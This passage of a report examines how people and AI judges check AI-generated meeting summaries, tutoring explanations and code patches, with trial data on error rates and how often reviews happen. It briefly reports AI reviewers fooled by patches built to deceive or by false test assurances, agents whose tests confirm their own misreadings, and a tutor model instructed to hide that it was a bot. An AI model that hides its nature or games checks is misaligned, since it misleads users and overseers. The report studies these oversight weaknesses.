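Aggregation gives the strongest protection, because people can check a list of themes by reading a sample of responses, and a few responses matched to the wrong theme barely affect the result. It doesn't protect individual respondents if an official uses the same output to decide how to treat one of them. It also doesn't help when a team summarises 10,000 separate meetings, since each group of colleagues relies on its own summary.

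When someone checks a single summary, their own knowledge of the source matters most. The doctors in California could report omissions because they had been in the room, a median of about four hours earlier. Memory of a conversation fades, especially for someone with many similar ones to keep apart, and most of the general practitioners who used AI notes saw more than 20 patients a day. Checking each summary before the next meeting or appointment is safer than leaving them all until evening.

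Links from each statement to the relevant point in the transcript help readers find invented statements faster, but they have the same limitation as Consult's example responses. A reader who follows every link sees only the parts of the source that the summary covers. Software could also list the parts of the transcript that no statement refers to, for the reader to skim for anything important. This would take much less time than rereading the whole transcript, though a team would have to test whether it helps readers catch more omissions.

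These aids don't help a reviewer who has no time to use them. Parker argues that organisations should protect the time the tools save so that social workers can use it for checking. If a tool saves 30 minutes of writing and a proper check takes ten, the organisation gains 20 minutes for other work. An organisation that fills all 30 with extra cases has in effect decided that nobody will check. Reviewers should also get more time to check a summary of a conversation between several people or through an interpreter than one of a routine update.

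If the manager missed the meeting, the organisation can have someone who was there approve the summary before anyone else relies on it.

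## Explanations for students, with and without a tutor's approval

A student who needs an explanation does not know what it should contain, so they cannot check it the way someone who attended a meeting can check its summary. The AI's provider can have a tutor approve each message before the student sees it, have a teacher read a sample of conversations afterwards, or leave the student as the only reader. Sampling, like any periodic human check, comes too late for students who have already read a wrong explanation. Providers mostly make this choice themselves, because EU law does not class tutoring that only gives feedback as high-risk.

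### How often students notice errors

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, built a chatbot to teach introductory statistics and planted factual errors in its answers. Their 177 participants worked on practice problems with access to the chatbot, an online textbook and search engines. They could report errors using a button under each answer, and earned a small bonus for doing so. According to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for those whose chatbot made none.

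At that rate, if 500 out of 10,000 explanations were wrong, students would catch about 75 and miss 425. Some participants may have noticed errors without reporting them, but their low scores suggest that many believed what they read.

Many students checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew, which doesn't work for someone who knows little or has the wrong idea. Others assumed the chatbot was more likely to be right than they were. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), a review of research on teaching with AI, similarly warns that fluent answers can be most persuasive to learners who know least.

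Complaints from students are therefore a poor guide to a tutor's accuracy. In *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026), students mostly described invented citations and facts. The researchers think this is because these errors are easy to check, while flawed reasoning goes unnoticed. Students may also forgive the mistakes they do see. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students usually explained away or played down mistakes by their tutors, human or AI.

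Changing how the chatbot answers helps learners somewhat. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, found that shorter answers made learners better at detecting logical errors, but no more likely to consult other sources. When the chatbot always expressed uncertainty, learners adopted fewer wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed.

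A check is more useful if it does not depend on knowing the rule. Suppose a chatbot tells a student that the two x's in (x + 6)/x cancel to leave 6. The student can try x = 2 and get 8/2, which is 4, not 6. A beginner may not think to do this, so the software should prompt them to. Many explanations, such as why a historical event happened, have no equivalent test.

### When wrong explanations do less harm

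Some errors matter less than these results suggest. In *Math Education with Large Language Models*, Kumar, Rothschild and colleagues tested explanations with arithmetic errors and wrong final answers. People learned less from these than from correct explanations, but more than from seeing only the correct answer. An explanation with an arithmetic error can still teach the right method.

Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Hallucinate*, randomly assigned 252 learners to receive no feedback on 12 maths problems, or feedback that was never wrong, wrong half the time or always wrong. Learners whose feedback was always wrong still improved more than those who received none. They also spent longer on the problems and were more confused, and the researchers suggest that noticing the errors made them think harder. Learners whose feedback was wrong half the time did not improve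 significantly more than those who received none.

This is weak support for relying on students to catch errors. Students are more likely to notice the errors of a tutor that is always wrong than those of one that is wrong 5% of the time, which they have good reason to trust. Learners with more prior knowledge were also better at recognising inaccurate feedback, so the students who most need help are again the least able to catch errors.

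### Feedback on a statistics exam

Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, studied a 38-task mock exam that 70 students took at the University of Munich. GPT-4 commented on each answer, and its prompt included the lecturers' correct solution. One of the researchers, who also grades the real exam, read all 2,389 comments, and a colleague checked the ones flagged as wrong. They found errors in 167 comments (7%), counting anything that might confuse a first-term student as an error.

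Of the 167 errors, 137 were in comments on wrong answers. About 11% of these comments contained an error, compared with 2.6% of comments on right answers, so students who needed correcting were about four times as likely to be misled.

Herklotz and colleagues distinguish errors that students can easily notice from plausible wrong explanations that they can't. When a student correctly gave an amount as 0.3021 euros, some comments described the answer as wrong because the model solution was 30 cents. In a question about cats and dogs, GPT-4 invented birds and fish. Students should usually notice such errors, though an unsure student may still lose confidence in a correct answer.

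The plausible errors are more worrying because a beginner could absorb them without suspecting anything. One task included a variable that recorded only whether a household had children, and 30 comments treated it as the number of children. Eight comments on other material confused ordered categories with unordered ones. In a survey, 93% of the students who had taken the mock exam rated the comments useful, so satisfaction evidently does not depend on accuracy.

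Having a teacher check a sample of comments would have worked fairly well here, because the same mistakes recurred across students. Two mistakes accounted for 64 of the 167 faulty comments. In one, GPT-4 kept using an old table after the exam introduced a new one, which spoiled almost half of the comments on that task. A teacher who read five comments on every task, or 190 in all, would have had about a 97% chance of seeing this mistake, and could then have changed the prompt.

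The lecturers had also used the same questions in a real exam a year earlier. If they still had the old answers, they could have tested the tool on them before any student saw its comments. Sampling is much less effective when students ask their own questions, because fewer errors repeat. The study used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so newer models may make fewer of these mistakes.

### A trial with a tutor approving each message

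*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial of the most closely supervised arrangement, run by Google's LearnLM team and Eedi, an online maths platform used in British schools. LearnLM is a language model trained further for teaching. The seven-week trial involved 165 students aged 13 to 15 at five schools.

When a student got the first question of a short unit wrong, the platform offered help. The researchers randomly assigned 91 students to receive written hints and 74 to receive tutoring by chat. For each chat session, the platform randomly chose whether a human tutor wrote the messages or LearnLM drafted them for a tutor to approve, edit or replace. All 17 tutors were qualified teachers.

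After adjustment for students' earlier performance, the success rates were:

| | Written hint | Human tutor | LearnLM with a tutor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same question, second attempt | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| First question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

LearnLM's 5.5-point advantage over human tutors on the next topic has a 95% interval of −1.4 to +12.4 points, so LearnLM might have been slightly worse. The researchers estimated a 93.6% probability that it was better. Their analysis seems to treat repeated sessions with the same student as separate observations, which would make the interval too narrow. The trial is good evidence that a supervised AI tutor can roughly match a human one on this platform, and weaker evidence that it can do better.

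### What the five errors show

LearnLM drafted 3,617 messages, and the tutors approved 2,691 (74.4%) without edits. The researchers report five factual errors, or 0.1% of all drafts, and no harmful content. They describe this as an audit of every message, but their methods section shows that they only counted the approved messages and looked for errors among the 926 drafts that tutors had edited or rewritten.

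Tutors had therefore already changed all five errors during the trial. The 0.1% is a minimum because it leaves out any wrong message that a tutor approved.

In *EduPanel* (2026), education experts caught 44% of the errors that researchers had planted in an AI judge's ratings of teaching videos. If the LearnLM tutors had caught errors at the same rate, the drafts would have contained about 11 errors, six of which would have reached students. Even if the tutors had caught only one in ten, about 50 drafts, or 1.4%, would have been wrong. The true error rate was probably low, but this calculation assumes that tutors catch every kind of error equally well.

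The five errors were fairly easy to spot. Three drafts misstated the student's own answer, for example as "certain" when the student had chosen "impossible". Another asked for three numbers instead of two, and one contained a word in Chinese characters. None was a plausible but wrong explanation of a mathematical idea. Perhaps LearnLM rarely produced those, since its messages were short and its prompt included the correct answer and the likely misconception. But tutors may also have approved some without noticing.

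Independent teachers could find out by reading a random sample of a few hundred approved messages. Without such a sample, LearnLM's 0.1% is not comparable to the 7% in Munich, where the researchers read every comment and used a broader definition of error.

### Taking the tutor away

Tutors edited drafts mainly for pacing (44.3% of edits), clarity (33.6%) and tone (19.5%), rather than to correct factual errors. Pacing edits affected about 410 messages, or 11% of all drafts. LearnLM often prompted students to explain a correct answer when they wanted to move on. One tutor said that "quite often the students just got frustrated" and lost interest.

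No group in the trial used LearnLM without a tutor, so the results don't show what would have happened if students had received LearnLM's messages unchanged. LearnLM was instructed to hide that it was a bot, and students saw the same screen in both kinds of session, although they knew that tutors might use AI. Students might be less patient with a tutor they knew was software. The trial also covered only multiple-choice maths questions with known answers and did not follow students long enough to measure lasting effects.

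Providers have a strong financial reason to remove the tutor. In a small simulation after the trial, tutors handled about 41 sessions an hour when supervising the AI, compared with 35 when working alone. This lowered the estimated cost per session by only 14%, from £1.00 to £0.86. The AI cost less than half a penny per session, so almost all the remaining cost was the tutor's time.

Less experienced supervisors would be cheaper, but they may be worse at catching errors. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), experienced tutors and people without tutoring experience used AI advice to judge whether tutors' responses were correct. The inexperienced group was more accurate overall because it followed the AI, but it also accepted more of the AI's wrong advice.

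Evidence on unsupervised tutors is less encouraging than the LearnLM trial. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) describes a two-year trial in 18 middle schools of Khanmigo, an AI tutor from the education non-profit Khan Academy. Khanmigo raised test scores by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, about as much as Khan Academy's exercises without the AI. Students used the tutor in only 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. In another experiment, an unrestricted chatbot reduced high school students' learning. A version that gave hints instead of answers avoided the harm, but students learned no more than those who practised with a textbook and notes.

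### Accuracy, teaching quality and learning

A correct explanation can still be bad teaching. *EduWild* (2026), which examines how chatbots set up by teachers fail in real use, includes failures such as explaining in full without asking what the student has tried, pitching an explanation at the wrong level, accepting a wrong answer, and rejecting a valid proof because it differs from the model answer. A reviewer who checked the chatbot's statements about mathematics but ignored the student's work could miss these failures. *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), a study of children using an AI tutor for programming tasks, therefore rates each message separately on whether it is factually correct, whether it identifies the child's mistake, and whether the child can act on it.

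Even an accurate explanation that students like may not help them learn. In November 2026, Asher and colleagues reported an experiment with 400 adults who could not yet write an equation for the length of fencing around a field. Participants practised on three problems and received one of four kinds of feedback. In the Socratic version, an AI tutor asked guiding questions after each mistake, and no human reviewed its messages. All participants then took a test without help.

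| Feedback | Test score on practised skills | Helpfulness rating (out of 6) | Practice time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer only | 41% | 4.2 | 6.8 min |
| Standard explanation | 48% | 4.4 | 6.8 min |
| Standard explanation plus an AI account of the person's error | 42% | 4.8 | 7.3 min |
| Socratic AI tutor | 54% | 5.0 | 13.3 min |

People rated feedback with explanations as more helpful than the correct answer alone, but explanations did not reliably improve their scores. Even if a reviewer correctly judged every AI explanation to be clear and accurate, students might learn no more from them than from the answer alone.

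The Socratic tutor raised scores on the practised skills by 9 percentage points, or 0.24 standard deviations, compared with the average of the two explanation groups. This gain was barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and the tutor showed no benefit on two further questions that went beyond those skills. Tutoring also took almost twice as long as the explanations, so spending the extra time on more practice problems might have helped as much. Teams should measure how well students solve new problems without help, and record how long the tutoring took.

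The same data can expose wrong explanations that nobody has noticed, including the students who were misled. Suppose students usually get the next practice question right 63% of the time, but only 28% after a wrong explanation, which is roughly what Li and colleagues found. If 20 students have read the same explanation, the software could alert a teacher whenever seven or fewer of them get the next question right. This would flag about 83% of explanations this harmful and only 1% of sound ones. The method requires a baseline for each question and won't work for an explanation that only one student sees.

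### Choosing a judge when experts are scarce

A team can measure learning only once students use the tool. Before that, someone must assess the explanations, and few experts may have time to do so. DeShong, Kannan and colleagues faced this problem with an AI coach for dental hygiene students. In *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), they propose narrowing down the candidate LLM judges first, so that experts spend their limited time on the most promising ones.

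The team decides what to measure, discards unusable scores, and compares judges that can run on its own computers with leading commercial ones. It then tests whether any judge favours its own model family, and whether the choice of coach depends on the judge. Finally, experts grade responses without seeing the judges' scores. The team keeps a judge if its scores match the experts' grades about as closely as those grades match each other.

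DeShong and colleagues tried the first five stages on two coaching models, with five judges scoring 1,200 responses on seven qualities. One model's average correctness score ranged from 0.73 to 0.95 depending on the judge, while no judge's scores for the two models differed by more than 0.04. If a school required a score of 0.9, whether a model passed would depend far more on the judge than on the model.

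Two of the three local judges passed the comparison with the commercial judges on six of the seven qualities, but the test was not demanding. The rank correlation between the two commercial judges' scores was only 0.58 for correctness and 0.34 for safety, so a local judge could match that level of agreement and still be unreliable. One commercial judge also rated 35 truncated responses, most of them full of repeated or invented text, as slightly more complete than the others.

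The experts have not yet graded anything, and an AI wrote the reference answers without expert checking. The method can save experts from grading the output of obviously bad candidates, but it cannot show that a candidate is fit to assess explanations for students, because judges can share errors. For a maths tutor, the expert stage should include plausible wrong explanations, because students are least likely to catch those errors.

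## Code suggestions reviewed before merging

Code suggestions depend less on one careful reader than summaries or explanations do, as long as their faults become visible when the code runs. A developer who doubts a piece of code can run it, while a student has few ways to test an explanation. Software teams also have other checks before and after human review, and they can usually withdraw a faulty change.

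### From suggestion to release

Suppose a developer at an online shop asks an AI agent to let customers download all their invoices as one file. The developer tries the result and opens a pull request, a proposed change that colleagues can inspect and discuss before merging it into the shared code. The checks along the way catch different defects:

| Check | Defect it could catch | Defect it could miss |
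|---|---|---|
| Developer who prompted the agent | The file contains orders instead of invoices | Problems in cases the developer doesn't try |
| Automated tests | The download crashes for a customer with no invoices | Anything that no test covers |
| Static analysis | The program never closes the files it opens | A wrong total from otherwise valid code |
| AI reviewer | The file omits the tax that the request mentioned | A plausible but wrong reading of the request |
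| Human reviewer | The team already has an export tool that does this | A small slip in a long change |
| Staged release | The download times out for customers with thousands of invoices | Faults that cause no errors or complaints |

Automated tests are valuable because a team writes them once and can rerun them on every later change with little effort. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which over 90% of GitHub projects had set up a service to build and check new code automatically. These services caught routine failures early, which left human reviewers more time for design questions.

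Many teams now add an LLM judge that comments on a change and may block it. On Microsoft's .NET team, every pull request automatically gets an AI review, whether a person or an agent wrote the code. AI review may not help much with the worst defects. Kamalı and colleagues cite a study in which reviewers with AI assistance found more of the minor problems but no more of the serious ones.

In a staged release, a small share of customers gets the new version first. Suppose those customers make 1,000 downloads on the first day. A fault that breaks 1% of downloads will cause about ten errors, which the team will probably notice, but a fault that breaks one in 10,000 has only about a 10% chance of appearing that day. If errors appear, the team can roll back before most customers have seen them.

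None of this helps much with silent faults, such as the authentication flaw described earlier. Suppose the agent's code doesn't check who is requesting an invoice, so a customer who changes a number in the web address gets somebody else's. Normal downloads still work, so unless someone tests for this, the team sees no errors and has no reason to roll back.

Developers who use AI may also be less alert to such flaws. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, describe an experiment in which 47 people did security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code and were more confident that it was secure.

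Poor maintainability can stay hidden even longer. If the agent writes a second export tool because it overlooked the first, both may work for a year, until a developer updates a tax rule in one and forgets the other. By then, other parts of the program may depend on both tools, so the team can't simply restore the old version.

### Passing tests and being acceptable

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark for coding agents, gives an agent a problem report from a real software project and runs tests on its fix. People screened the tests for fairness, but many of them are too weak. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) found that of 14,446 fixes from 39 agents that passed the original tests, 2,682 (18.6%) failed a strengthened set.

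Models may also have memorized the answers. Shen and colleagues showed Claude Opus 5.5 only the problem reports and asked it to write the official fixes. It reproduced 67% of the changed lines that did not appear in the reports, including every such line for 38 of 67 problems. A high score on this benchmark is therefore poor evidence that an agent can solve new problems in a team's own code.

Stronger tests, however, can reject acceptable fixes. The strengthened tests came from the official fixes, so a test may require a detail that the problem report never mentioned, such as the exact wording of an error message.

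Project maintainers also care about things that ordinary tests don't measure. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 19,450 review comments on 3,177 pull requests written by agents. Besides functional errors, reviewers often raised problems with documentation, code structure, style, testing and security. In the invoice example, a maintainer could reasonably reject the second export tool even if it passed every test.

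An agent often writes the tests as well as the code. If it has misread "all invoices" as "all paid invoices", it will probably write tests that expect only the paid ones, and the code will pass them. Someone who knows what the customer asked for should at least check the cases the tests cover, which may be quicker than checking the code.

### What AI reviewers do with plausible but wrong code

Shen and colleagues tested whether AI reviewers can catch errors that ordinary tests miss. They used 90 agent-written patches (sets of code changes) for Django, a Python web framework, all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The researchers classed 55 of the patches as wrong, mostly because they failed the stronger tests. Three Claude models reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work a model does before it answers. The reviewers could run the code and write their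 own tests.

They accepted this many of the 55 wrong patches:

| Reviewer | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | 37 | 26 | 25 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 36 | 33 | 27 |
| Haiku 5.5 | 43 | 35 | 28 |

Even the best setting let through 45% of the wrong patches. False alarms were less common. At medium effort, Opus rejected 2 of the 35 correct patches.

Suppose 16.7% of 1,000 patches that pass a team's tests are wrong, the rate Shen and colleagues found for Django. At these rates, Opus at medium effort would block 88 of the 167 wrong patches, but it would also block 48 correct ones. Of the patches it accepted, 9.1% would still be wrong. That is a useful improvement for less than ten cents a review, but it is not enough to replace every other check.

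Adding a different model helped more than giving the same model more effort. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 wrong patches. At high effort it caught two more but missed one it had caught at medium, and each review cost about 2.6 cents more. Haiku at high effort rejected five patches that Opus at medium had accepted, and cost about 0.8 cents a review. Running Opus a second time would probably achieve less, since its verdicts didn't change when the researchers repeated 20 of its reviews.

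Twenty-one wrong patches still got past both Opus at medium and Haiku at high. If their misses had been independent, about 13 would have, so the coincident-failure ratio is about 1.6. Rejecting a patch whenever either model objects would also reject four to six of the 35 correct ones, instead of two. All the reviewers were Claude models, so the experiment didn't test whether a model from another company would share fewer misses.

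A reviewer's comments can be more useful than its verdict. Across all models and settings, the reviewers accepted wrong patches 290 times, and in 111 of those reviews they described the defect that made the patch wrong. A developer who sees only the verdict would miss the description. Teams should display comments on accepted changes too, at least those that describe a possible functional error.

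The results may make the reviewers look worse than they are. An AI model that classified the 55 wrong patches judged that 32 failed tests of behaviour the problem report did not require. Of the six it judged to have clearly broken a requirement, Opus at medium effort accepted only one. Six cases are too few to establish a rate, and the model that classified the patches was itself Claude Opus 5.5. Two of the three researchers work for Trust My Bot, whose software uses an AI reviewer to approve changes.

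AI reviewers may do worse when someone tries to fool them. Shen and colleagues cite a study in which an AI judge averaged only 55.4% accuracy at detecting security patches designed to deceive. An AI reviewer that reads "all tests passed" may also search less carefully, as the LLM auditors did when Liu and Gao gave them false assurances.

No people reviewed the 90 patches, so the experiment cannot show whether a human reviewer would have caught more. People also have trouble with plausible code. In Rahman and colleagues' *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 385 developers decided whether to accept proposed changes. They accepted more of the incorrect changes when the code was more complex. Telling them that an AI had written the code made no clear difference.

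### Whether people review the changes

Most AI-written pull requests in a large public sample from GitHub show no sign of human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 of them in projects with at least 100 stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. It found that 61% had no recorded review and another 23% had comments only from AI agents. People visibly took part in 15.9%.

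The low overall figure seems to depend largely on which projects use agents, so it doesn't necessarily mean that people read AI-written code less than other code. In projects with pull requests from both AI agents and people, human involvement was almost equal, at 30.1% for the AI's pull requests and 30.8% for people's. In the remaining projects, people visibly took part in only about 10% of the AI's pull requests. Duma and colleagues also counted a pull request without comments as unreviewed, even if somebody had read and silently approved it.

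People also comment differently on AI-written pull requests. In the projects with both human and AI authors, about 26% of human comments on AI-written pull requests were instructions to an AI agent, such as telling it to fix a failed check, compared with 1.6% on human-written ones. Someone who tells an agent to fix a failed check has seen the check's result but may not have read the code.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers only merged pull requests. The share of agent-written ones that no human had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 towards 14% by early 2026, about the same as for human-written code. But for 40.1% of agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had prompted the agent.

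Agarwal and colleagues found that counting the developer who instructed the agent as an independent reviewer can reverse the comparison between AI-written and human-written code. For catching errors, it seems better to treat that developer as the author, because a developer who gave a wrong or ambiguous instruction is likely to read the result with the same mistake in mind.

Reviews can also become less thorough without disappearing. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examines open-source AI projects from 224 organisations, which merged 54,000 to 162,000 pull requests a quarter. It compares early 2024, before the researchers could detect any AI-written pull requests, with late 2025 and the first half of 2026.

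People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as in early 2024. The share for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the researchers gave each contributor equal weight. People reviewed a much smaller share of changes from 42 accounts that used automation to submit hundreds of changes a quarter. For such accounts, the share was about half in early 2024 and less than 30% at its lowest point in the later period.

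By June 2026, human comments per thousand lines of reviewed code had fallen much further, to 36% of the early-2024 level for AI-assisted changes and 46% for others. Bodkin and colleagues read this as a sign that reviewers were paying less attention.

But reviewers may have been writing about as many comments as before, spread over far more code. The amount of code from a typical regular contributor rose by 183%, and by 202% for those with evidence of AI use. If contributors with AI submit three times as much code and get 36% as many comments per line, they receive about 9% more comments in total. This is a rough calculation, because the figures for code and comments cover somewhat different sets of changes. AI code may also need fewer comments on matters such as formatting, which would lower the number of comments per line without making review less effective.

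### What happens in companies

Evidence from companies is more encouraging. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) uses records from Jellyfish, a company that helps firms track their engineers' work. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, so the researchers compared changes in work at firms that had just adopted them with changes at firms that had not yet done so. This isolates the effect of the tools only if work would otherwise have changed similarly in both groups.

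The August version of the paper reports that AI agents raised the number of pull requests by 23%, while any increase in completed tasks was at most 12%. Reviews took longer, included more comments, and more often led to revisions. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, a study of more than 100,000 GitHub developers, similarly found that AI tools raised the number of saved code changes by 180% but the number of projects by only 50%.

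According to Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, the November version of Chen and Stratton's paper covers 720,542 engineers at 655 firms and reports larger effects:

| Measure | Change after a firm adopts AI agents |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Completed tasks | +13.7% (borderline significance) |
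| Bug reports per developer | No significant change |

Lines of code rose only slightly faster than pull requests, so comments per line must have risen by roughly 30%, whereas they fell by more than half in Bodkin and colleagues' open-source projects. The firms had moved people from writing code to reviewing it. Chen and Stratton estimate that coding work fell by 22.7% and review work rose by 43.4%. Moving people to review is one way to relieve the overload in the earlier capacity calculation, but open-source projects can't usually reassign volunteers.

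Some of the extra comments may have come from AI reviewers, which 79.1% of the firms used, although people still did most of the reviewing. Woodruff also suspects that firms that pay to analyse their engineers' work are more disciplined than most. Bug reports cover only the faults people noticed, so the study can't rule out a rise in security flaws.

Developers say they are stricter with AI-written code. In the survey for *Plausible Is Not Enough*, 61.1% of 239 practitioners said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written pull request. If some uncertainty remained, 43.9% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a colleague's. In the experiment with 385 developers, however, the AI label made no clear difference to what people accepted, which gives some reason to doubt these answers.

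### Should people stop reading every line?

Some developers argue that people should no longer review code line by line. Agarwal and colleagues analysed a sample of 3,100 blog posts and online discussions to map the arguments. The case for stopping begins with the overload discussed earlier. If a reviewer with 200 pull requests in a two-week cycle can only skim them, the team may be choosing between automated checks and review in name only.

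On this view, people should decide what the software ought to do and inspect the riskiest changes, while tests, monitoring and AI reviewers cover the rest. Some leading AI companies are moving this way. Bodkin and colleagues report that Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, described a development process there that relies on automatic reviews, with people stepping in only in exceptional cases. According to O'Reilly, Fiona Fung, a director of engineering for Claude Code, said in June 2026 that verification, code review and security had replaced writing code as the team's bottlenecks.

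The speed of review also matters financially. Woodruff reports that Chen and Stratton simulated software output up to 2031. Output rises by 57.8% and then levels off if review continues at its present pace, but rises by 341.4% if review speeds up as much as coding. The simulation doesn't show whether teams can review that much faster without missing more defects.

The main argument for keeping human review is that, besides catching defects, developers who read a change carefully learn how that part of the program works, which helps them repair it later. Agarwal and colleagues describe a possible vicious circle in which shallow reviews leave developers with less understanding, so their next reviews are worse. In Chen and Stratton's data, people who already knew the code carried out 82.8% of reviews, which suggests why this matters. If nobody learns the new code, firms will eventually run out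 of such reviewers.

Woodruff adds that slow review may mean that review is working. Bug reports did not rise, even though the firms received more changes and, according to Chen and Stratton's model, the changes were of lower quality. Woodruff infers that reviewers caught the extra errors. That is plausible, but better tests or AI reviewers could have caught some of them, and reviewers may have spent part of the extra time on style.

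Pressure to merge more code could weaken review before anyone has shown that review is unnecessary. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. A team can meet such a target by producing better changes or by reviewing them less carefully, and the count of merged pull requests would be the same either way.

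People who want to end line-by-line review need to show that few additional defects escape without it. A company could randomly assign routine changes to human review or to automated checks alone, and compare how many cause incidents. It would need about 2,300 changes in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in the incident rate from 1% to 2%. Some faults would not cause incidents, so security experts would also have to inspect a sample from both groups. And the company would have to follow the code long enough to see whether it became harder to change.

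Supporters of human review need to show that reviewers catch serious defects in code that has already passed tests and AI review. The number of comments reviewers leave doesn't establish this. Supporters also need evidence that people later use what they learn from reading the code, such as data showing that teams repair failures faster in code someone has read closely.

Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", in which independent auditors choose a piece of work and ask the people responsible to explain it without AI assistance. If they can't, development of that work stops until they can. The audits are meant for leading AI companies, and nobody has tried them yet. A lighter version might suit an ordinary software team that wants to stop reading every line but still needs people who can fix the program when it fails.

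Whether code needs human review also depends on the software. *Agentic Code Review* (Osmani, 2026) contrasts a solo developer who has no users with a team that maintains a ten-year-old application. Automated checks may already be enough for an internal dashboard with good tests and easy rollback, but the evidence so far does not justify removing the human reviewer for code that handles logins, payments, personal data or deletion.

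*Who Pays the Review Cost?* cites a study of the 1,000 most popular GitHub projects, of which 118 had a policy on AI contributions. About three-quarters of those policies required human involvement. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that requiring human approval only for important changes could shorten waiting times, while requiring it for every change would lengthen them.

A team that adopts such a policy should choose changes for human review based on what the code can affect, as well as what the AI reviewer flags. The invoice download gives access to customers' personal data. Even if it is only 40 lines long and passes every automated check, someone other than the developer who prompted the agent should log in as one customer and try to download another's invoices.

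## Testing the whole pipeline, reviewers included

Logging in as one customer to request another's invoices tests a single code change. Before relying on reviewers in general, a team also needs to know how many faulty outputs they let through, which researchers have seldom measured. *From authoring to editing* (Raka, Van Deusen and Wiberg, 2026) reports that no study has checked whether trainee doctors catch errors in AI-drafted notes, or whether the notes they sign are accurate. Studies have measured time instead. At five academic health centres, trainees who used AI drafting tools saved 94 minutes in every eight hours of scheduled work, compared with 13 minutes for users overall. Trainees may have had more writing to do, but they may also have checked less, and timings alone can't show how much each contributed.

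### Why the usual signals mislead

Most teams already know how often reviewers approve drafts, how much they edit them, how often they agree with the LLM judge, and how many users complain. All of these numbers can look good even if nobody reads the drafts.

A high approval rate is ambiguous because the number of corrections depends on both how often drafts contain errors and how often reviewers catch them. Measuring edit distance, the size of the corrections, doesn't solve this. A reviewer who restores a missing "not" changes one word and reverses a decision, while one who dislikes the style may rewrite half the page. For *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (2026), eight coders examined AI-drafted notes from 200 medical visits. Some edits corrected facts, while others added specialist detail, expressed how certain a diagnosis was, put patients' words into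 medical terms, or shortened the text.

Reviewers' agreement with the judge can rise when they stop reading the summaries it didn't flag. In the running example, suppose a reviewer reviews all 1,300 flagged summaries correctly and approves the other 8,700 unread. The reviewer then agrees with the judge on 9,050 of the 10,000 summaries, or 90.5%. A perfect reviewer, who also found the 150 defects that the judge missed, would agree with it on only 89%.

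The number of complaints depends on whether users notice errors and report them. If 200 defective summaries go out and users report 15% of them, the team receives 30 complaints. If users come to trust the tool and report only 5%, the team receives 10, although the summaries are no better. Each complaint may still identify a real defect, so the team should investigate them all, but a month with few complaints is not evidence of good review.

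### Partial-audit bias

Auditors often check only the outputs that a reviewer edited or the judge flagged, because they expect to find problems there. This causes partial-audit bias, in which the audit includes the defects the pipeline caught but leaves out most of those it missed. The count of factual errors in the LearnLM trial had this bias because it covered only drafts that tutors had changed.

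Medical statisticians call the same problem verification bias. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give a made-up example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. Of the 100 with abnormal scans, 75 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, only 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in five.

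Among people who had a biopsy, the scan detected 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But only 40 of the 400 people with normal scans had a biopsy, compared with 75 of the 100 people with abnormal scans. At the cancer rates found in those biopsies, there would be about 50 cancers among all the people with normal scans and about 67 among all those with abnormal scans. The scan's corrected detection rate is therefore 67 out of 117, or 57%.

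The correction works badly when auditors check few of the unflagged cases. In the running example, suppose they check all 1,300 flagged summaries and a random 100 of the 8,700 that the judge passed. Each defect among those 100 stands for 87 in the full set, so the estimate of the judge's detection rate changes greatly with every one they find:

| Defects found among the 100 passed summaries | Estimated defects the judge missed | Estimated detection rate |
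|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 87 | 80% |
| 2 | 174 | 67% |
| 3 | 261 | 57% |

The true rate is 70%, and auditors would have at least a 15% chance of getting each of these results. Cronin and Vickers found a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported 100% detection after correction. The study had found no missed cases among those it verified, and a single missed case would have lowered the figure to 70%.

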